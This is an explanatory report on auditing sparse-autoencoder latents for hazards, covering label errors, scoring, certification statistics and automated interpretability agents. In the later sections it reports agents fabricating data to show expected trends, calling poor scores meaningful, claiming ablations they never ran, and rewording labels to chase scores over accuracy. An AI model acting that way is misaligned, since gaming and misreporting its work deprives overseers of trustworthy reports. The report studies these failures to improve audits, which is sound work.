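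Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents where both labels had passed their automatic tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, each described a different part of what the latent did, and for another 23, the label based on output was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Even a label that passes its tests is often incomplete if it is based on activating text.

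The omission can matter for an audit. EleutherAI ran its pipeline on the latents that Marks and colleagues had found in their biased classifier of professors and nurses. One latent fired on unrelated function words and punctuation, and the labelling model could find no pattern in them. But the tokens it promoted were "her", "she", "herself" and other female pronouns. An auditor looking for gender bias could easily have skipped a latent labelled "function words and punctuation".

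Reducing this error takes relatively little compute, since listing the tokens that a latent promotes requires only a single matrix multiplication. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels combining both kinds of evidence generally did best on both kinds of test. However, the list can only contain tokens from the model's vocabulary, and some latents may have effects that are hard to express that way.

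The same method produced labels for some apparently dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents with no recorded activations and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents from the model's running total of activations and 9 percent of those from its neuron layers. Many needed only a two-token prompt, which is unlike ordinary text, so some of these latents may never matter in normal use. Still, the result is another reason to be cautious about dismissing latents that appear dead.

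Some labels misdescribe the text that activates the latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which also reported the "living rooms" latent that does not fire on French, found a latent that could separate Italian examples from others almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another was labelled "statistical or numerical data and measurements", although it appeared to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

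The researchers caught both mistakes because they already had examples with known answers. They noticed that a latent was surprisingly good at a task, then read its label and saw that the label did not fit. They chose these cases because they were interesting, so the study does not give an overall error rate. *DECODE* estimates that labels explain about half of a dictionary's latents well, which is a better guide, though a rough one.

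### Labels that fit many latents

A label can also be true of a latent without distinguishing it from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82 percent shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 latents in 18 layers.

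McCann also calculates that identifying one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, and that a label provides 6.65 of them on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven latents.

Latents that share a label can behave differently. According to the notes that accompany some of the labels, some "plural nouns" latents fire in algebra, others in scientific writing or code, and others in several languages. Some help the model predict "are" or "were". A researcher who reported that a model used "a plural nouns latent" would not be telling readers which of these it was.

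The 82 percent figure probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary, because the latents come from two models and many layers, and the collection concentrates on a few topics, especially grammar. The labels were also all written by people, and nearly three quarters have three words or fewer. McCann expects machine-written labels to be worse but did not measure them. But exact repeats may be less common among machine-written labels, since many that Paulo and colleagues print are a full sentence long.

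There is some evidence that machine-written labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared the labels of 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the latents' directions. Existing labels on Neuronpedia tended to be broader than those from the paper's new method, which makes very different latents more likely to get similar labels. Since the paper was promoting that method, an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

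Detection cannot catch this kind of error because it compares text on which a latent fires with random text. "Plural nouns" may get a high score for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a harder test, in which the scoring model must distinguish passages that activate one latent from passages that activate a similar one. If the label fits both latents equally well, it should score about 50 percent, the same as guessing. The test compares each latent with eight of its neighbours, using four pairs of passages for each. McCann has not yet tried it on machine-written labels.

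Shared labels would matter most to an auditor who wanted to save labour by investigating one latent and applying the result to others with the same label. If a dictionary had ten latents labelled "dishonesty", investigating one might show that it fires only when the model processes text about dishonest fictional characters. This would be weak evidence about the other nine, one of which might fire when the model itself is lying.

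### Scores from models and from people

There is mostly reassuring evidence that the language models used for automatic scoring judge labels as people do. Jin and colleagues asked three people to do the same job as the models in their labelling pipeline. For each of 30 latents, an annotator read passages that activated the latent, wrote a description, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotators on 97.3 percent of these predictions.

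Agreement was weaker for the scores themselves. Across latents, scores based on human predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with scores based on the model's predictions, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators. Paulo and colleagues found slightly lower agreement when people instead rated how well 81 labels fitted particular passages. Those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

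These results suggest that a language model can replace a person at this task, at least for ordinary latents, so nobody would have to pay people to score millions of labels. But the results do not show that the labels are correct, because both the annotators and the model worked from a small set of passages that activate the latent. If those passages all contained words beginning with S, both would probably write "words beginning with S" and miss that the latent does not fire on "short". They would also agree on the broad label for the "stop" latent.

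The test passages were also fairly easy to judge. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round shapes, and more than half of the 15 new passages obviously have nothing to do with them. Close agreement on passages like these is weak evidence that people and models would agree on whether a conversation involved strategic deception. People disagree with each other about such cases, so a scoring model could match one expert and contradict another.

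### Finding hazards and ruling them out

How much these errors matter depends on what the auditor does with the labels. In a search for candidates, a wrong label usually wastes only time. An auditor who looks into a latent labelled "sabotage" and finds that it fires on articles about railway history can move on to the next one.

An auditor who wants to certify that a dictionary has no hazardous latents needs a stricter standard, because a single wrong label could make the certificate false. Hazards may also be so rare that ordinary measures of accuracy are useless. Suppose that 100 of the 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary are hazardous. A system that labelled every latent "harmless" would be right 99.9997 percent of the time but miss every hazard.

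Now suppose the labels do contain some information, and an auditor uses them to sort latents into "possibly hazardous" and "harmless". The table assumes that each latent, hazardous or not, is equally likely to be missorted, and that the errors are independent.

| Error rate | Hazards missed, on average | False alarms | Real hazards among the alarms | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
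| 10% | 10 | 3.4 million | 1 in 38,000 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1 | 340,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 34,000 | 1 in 340 | 90% |

With an error rate of 1 percent, the labels would be useful for a search. The flagged latents would include 99 of the 100 hazards and 340,000 false alarms, and someone could spend a minute on each in a little under three person-years. A random search would have to cover about 100 times as many latents to find as many hazards.

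The same labels would not be enough to certify that a dictionary contains no hazardous latents. Even if the auditor investigated every flagged latent perfectly, they would more likely than not miss at least one hazard. Checking a few thousand of the latents labelled "harmless" at random would almost certainly find nothing, because only about one in 34 million would be hazardous.

A label can describe a latent badly without adding to the error rate in this table. Someone who reads "names of researchers" for a latent about Italy will still correctly conclude that it is probably harmless. So although *DECODE* estimates that about half of the latents lack a good label, the error rate here need not be 50 percent, and it could be quite low for ordinary latents.

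For hazardous latents, though, the rate could be much higher than the table assumes. Of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues found to control malicious behaviour in GPT-4o, only two had descriptions likely to alarm an auditor. At that proportion, an auditor would put 80 of every 100 hazardous latents in the "harmless" group. Ten latents from a single study are too few to establish a general rate, but they give reason not to estimate it from labels for harmless subjects such as living rooms and plural nouns.

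The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If a labelling model tends to describe a passage's style and miss the intentions behind it, it could mislabel a whole family of hazardous latents in the same way. A second model given the same passages might make the same mistake, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it seemed. A labelling model could also mislead the auditor about what it had found.

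## Automated agents that investigate latents

A model that writes labels has to work from whatever passages it receives. An agent, meaning a language model that can run tools and choose its next step from the results, can look for more evidence. Several research groups have built agents that investigate latents in roughly this way:

1. Read some examples and propose several explanations.
2. Write texts that should activate the latent if an explanation is right, and near misses that should not.
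3. Run these texts through the model under study and record the latent's activation.
4. Steer or ablate the latent and see what changes in the output (some agents skip this step).
5. Drop or revise any explanation that made wrong predictions, and repeat.

Step 3 can show the agent that it is wrong. For example, Neuronpedia's standard method described one latent in the small model Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions ending in "n't". An agent called SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the description to "can't".

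### What three agents test

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose four explanations of a latent from ten passages, write test sentences, read the activations, and decide whether to accept, reject, revise or keep testing each explanation. They scored the final labels on generative and predictive accuracy. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the label alone that activate the latent at least half as strongly as its best example. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score, comparing predicted activations with real ones on passages not used to write the label.

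Averaged over 12 layers in three models, SAGE's labels scored 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, and 0.71 on predictive accuracy, compared with 0.64. SAGE investigates a latent by writing sentences to activate it, which is also the task that generative accuracy measures, so the larger gain there is unsurprising. The sample was small, with ten latents per layer.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's explanation agent, FeatureExplainer, tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls. It then ranks the competing explanations on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores. The refined explanation beat the original one-shot explanation for 64 percent of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

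These figures are less impressive than they look because each one-shot label competed against as many as four refined ones. If the winner were picked at random from all five, a refined label would win 80 percent of the time, or somewhat less if the loop sometimes stopped early. By this standard, the stronger models' refinements did about as well as chance, and GPT-4o mini's did worse.

Individual cases are better evidence that the loop can help. The agent found that one latent, labelled as knowledge and understanding of technology, responded to informal French. For another latent, explanations about computer code and about medical research both passed the tests, so the agent reported that a single label was not enough.

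The most thorough of the three agents is DAFI, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Input to Output*. It looks for three things: what activates the latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. To test the first, it writes texts that fit its explanation and texts just outside it. To test the second, it forces the latent's activation up in a context where the latent already fires, and measures the change in the score of each possible next token. The label for the output then gets a score of

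(increases the label covers − decreases the label covers) ÷ all increases

The subtraction penalises labels so vague that they also cover tokens the latent suppresses. Liu and colleagues found that under an earlier version of the score, which had no subtraction, a broad label could score highly by covering everything.

Finally, a language model rates how well the evidence supports the proposed connection. One latent responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Among 215 latents with good descriptions of both their inputs and outputs, only 29 percent had the same meaning for each, which strengthens the case for labels that cover both.

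DAFI's first attempts passed all three tests for 20 of 250 latents, and its final ones passed for 200. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the agent used these same scores to guide its revisions and choose its best attempt. DAFI also scored 91 percent on describing what activates a latent, against 78 percent for SAGE, but the comparison favours DAFI because only DAFI had been working towards that score. More reassuringly, two of the researchers rated 40 of the explained connections without seeing the automatic scores. One agreed with the automatic pass or fail result on 95 percent of them, and the other on 92.5 percent.

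The table compares the agents with the five claims of a deep dive.

| Claim | SAGE | FeatureExplainer | DAFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Near misses written by the agent | 12 matched controls | Texts just outside the explanation |
| Sensitivity | Sentences written from the explanation | 12 texts that should activate it | Texts that fit the explanation |
| Downstream effect | Not tested | Optional steering, not used in the ranking | Changes in next-token scores |
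| Not a neuron | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Recurrence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

An audit doesn't need the last two claims. The more serious gap is in sensitivity, because all three agents test it mainly on text they wrote themselves. Bricken and colleagues could compare their Arabic latent with an independent test over 40 million tokens. An agent that writes 12 sentences about deception tests only whether the latent fires on the agent's own idea of deception. Even if the latent fired on all 12, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would be 22 percent. DAFI's test of downstream effect is also narrow, since a latent could change how a model behaves over a long conversation without having much effect on the next token.

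DAFI has one promising way to find activations that the usual examples miss. It can insert each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary into a short template and check which ones make the latent fire. One latent did not fire on any token by itself, but when the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "flawless" and "manageable". A search like this could reveal a one-word trigger that never appears in ordinary text, but for a trigger of two arbitrary tokens there are about 66 billion combinations to try.

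### When experts wrote the labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared agents, one-shot labels and people in a small study for the SPAR research programme in autumn 2025. They first checked one-shot labels for the first 50 latents in a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B. The labels came from Delphi, the library that Paulo and colleagues released. A label failed if it did not cover most of the latent's activations, missed edge cases, had unclear boundaries, left out an obvious effect on the output, or was too long to be useful.

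Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the latent was better explained by its output. Two were wrong, including one that described a latent as detecting "short substrings" when it fired on tokens ending in "u". The other three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14. An auditor might accept these three, which would leave 16 failures, or 32 percent.

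Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with tools aimed at these failures. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, write test sentences, steer the model, save notes and score its own labels. They also asked interpretability researchers to label the same latents using Neuronpedia, which let the researchers test prompts and try steering. The table gives the average scores, in percent, on the 27 latents that had all three kinds of label. The embedding score measures how close a label is in meaning to passages that activate the latent.

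| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, in one pass | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent's extra work did not improve its results, and the experts came last by a wide margin. Yet Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' labels the best of the three because the labels covered edge cases, set clear boundaries and described effects on the output.

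One explanation is that many latents have no clean description. The pattern is much noisier below the top of the activation range, where more than 98 percent of activations fall, so an accurate label needs many qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour this explanation, though they call the evidence weak. It fits the lower scores for latents whose activity was spread over many tokens. The best label's score averaged 92 percent when a single token accounted for at least half of a latent's activity, and 77 percent when no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

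The other explanation is that accurate detail lowers the score. For a latent that fires on "so far", Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection, while the expert's label, which also mentioned "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 percent. A messy latent cannot explain the lower score, since the shorter label did well on the same latent. The scoring model probably had trouble applying the longer label.

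Both explanations may be true. Messy latents could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but they can't easily explain why the experts did so much worse than both on the same latents. The scoring is a likelier explanation for that. Some of the experts' labels may also have been wrong. The people who judged the experts' labels the best had also set the criteria, and the experts had written their labels to meet them. A blind comparison by outside judges would help settle this.

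The agent's behaviour also suggests that the score was a poor guide. On one latent, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 percent improvement. It rarely used the steering tool, because knowing a latent's effect on the output did not raise the score. In several runs, it found the right explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept whichever scored highest beat both the agent and Delphi.

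The study is too small to show that agents can't do better. Its 50 latents came from the start of the index, and Parkhamchuk and Payne do not show that these are typical of the dictionary. The agent and the scorer both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and much stronger ones are now available.

### Whether stronger models would do better

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan experiments on eight machine-learning research problems. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. The study measured efficiency by how much computing time each model needed to match a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.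 The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Investigating a latent requires similar skills, such as choosing a test that would distinguish two explanations and knowing when to abandon one. When Jaffe and Sherburn had one model spend more time thinking between experiments, the model often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop, both of which an auditor would want an agent to do.

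But the problems in *TasteVal* came with a reliable score, which an agent investigating a latent doesn't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the models on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the score. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

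Models may also be weaker at deciding what to investigate. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by agents with the work that human research communities went on to do, and found that the agents fell well short. An agent auditing a latent could therefore test the obvious explanations efficiently but never think of the dangerous one.

A stronger model than Haiku would probably have used Parkhamchuk and Payne's tools better, but it might also have been better at optimizing for the score. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, but they partly credit the prompts and problems they had carefully designed to prevent it.

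### The price of investigating every latent

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. At those prices, investigating all 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $13 million to $58 million. The earlier estimate for human deep dives was $48 billion, and even one minute of expert attention per latent came to about $40 million.

The table compares the other agents on the same scale. Liu and colleagues report token counts rather than dollar costs, so the last two rows assume a price of $1 per million tokens.

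| Agent | Tokens per latent | Cost per latent | Cost for 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureExplainer with GPT-4o mini | 17,000 | $0.006 | $0.2 million |
| FeatureExplainer at GPT-5.4 prices | 17,000 | $0.41 | $14 million |
| DAFI | 758,000 | $0.76 | $26 million |
| Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent | 13.3 million | $13.30 | $450 million |

The second row multiplies the measured cost in the first by the ratio of the two models' prices. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's projection for GPT-5.4 is lower, at 12 cents, but their projection for GPT-4o mini is only a third of the cost they measured. Liu and colleagues used Claude Code, with only basic instructions, as a baseline. It passed all three of their tests on 19 of 25 latents, so purpose-built tools seem to save a lot of money with little loss of quality.

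DAFI can also learn from earlier investigations by keeping notes on which corrections worked. After 120 latents, its pass rate on a separate set of 50 had risen from 58 to 92 percent, and the average number of rounds had fallen from 4 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from the first 20 latents.

FeatureExplainer took about three minutes per latent, so a thousand copies running at once could get through 34 million latents in around ten weeks. None of these agents investigates a latent in full depth, and a version that measured sensitivity properly would cost more. At a hundred dollars per latent, the total would still be only $3.4 billion, a fourteenth of the cost of using people. A government or a large AI company could pay that if it trusted the results.

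### Checking the agents

The estimate of 20 hours for a typical deep dive includes three hours for a second person to check the work and write it up. Checking agents' reports that carefully for all 12 million live Sonnet latents would take 18,000 person-years. At $70 an hour, each check would cost $210, more than a hundred times the cost of the agent's investigation. *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own experience with agents, also identifies human verification as the main bottleneck.

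Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. When a bug stopped one from producing results, it might make up data showing the expected trend. Agents also described poor scores as "meaningful signal" and mistook obvious errors for breakthroughs. *MechEvalAgent*, a project for evaluating interpretability agents, found that some agents claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not.

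If the agent has to save every test sentence and activation, a program can catch some of this by rerunning the sentences and flagging any activations that differ from the saved ones. Goodfire also has a second agent criticise the first one's work. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that check whether another agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. It also warns that researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate these checking agents.

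Rerunning an agent's tests won't reveal tests it should have run but didn't. In SAGE, GPT-5 plays every role, and in DAFI a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes the explanations, designs the tests and does most of the judging. If that model associates deception only with characters lying in stories, it will write a label about lying characters and test it on more stories of that kind. Liu and colleagues had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejudge the evidence, and it agreed on 87 percent of the pass decisions for output labels and 80 percent for the connections. Because GPT-5.6 Sol saw the same evidence, it could correct a misreading but couldn't make up for a missing test. An auditor could reduce this problem by having a different model, or a person, write some of the test texts without seeing the first agent's explanation.

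Checking a random sample of reports would give only an overall error rate, but people could check every report on a shortlist of latents. Spending three hours on each of the 1,758 safety-related latents that Weng and colleagues collected would take under three person-years, compared with 18 if people did the full deep dives themselves.

### Testing agents on known answers

The best way to test whether an agent can be trusted is to give it components whose function researchers already know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) did this with components from six published circuit studies. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but a single pass over a fixed set of results did about as well.

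Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison. Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, down to the individual attention heads, and could guess roughly how another worked without running any experiments. The published answers were not always reliable either. One study described a head as attending to the previous token, but on ordinary text that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. They also gave the agent increasingly scrambled results for the circuit it had memorised. Its accuracy eventually fell sharply, which suggests it was not relying on memory alone.

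Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small networks rather than published circuits. Other researchers had trained these networks to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, and together they had 163 components of known function. The best agent chose the correct role from five broad options for 79 percent of components, compared with 44 percent for always guessing the most common role. Its written descriptions were less accurate, and no model averaged more than 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started with a sensible explanation but went wrong while testing it, because they planned an incomplete test or wrote code that failed.

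A little evidence also comes from individual neurons. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested their system's search for relevant units on a small model trained on Python code, in which other researchers had identified four important neurons by hand. The search found two of the four in under two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day. The other two were not a fair test, because one responded to both kinds of quotation mark that the search was trying to tell apart, and the other had its effect in a part of the network that the system was not measuring.

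None of these studies tested agents on dictionary latents with known meanings, which is the test an auditor most needs. Researchers could start with latents that have a known effect on behaviour, such as the misalignment latents that Vetter and colleagues found in open-weight models. They could mix these with a few hundred ordinary latents, give the whole set to an agent without saying which were which, and count how many it reported as dangerous.
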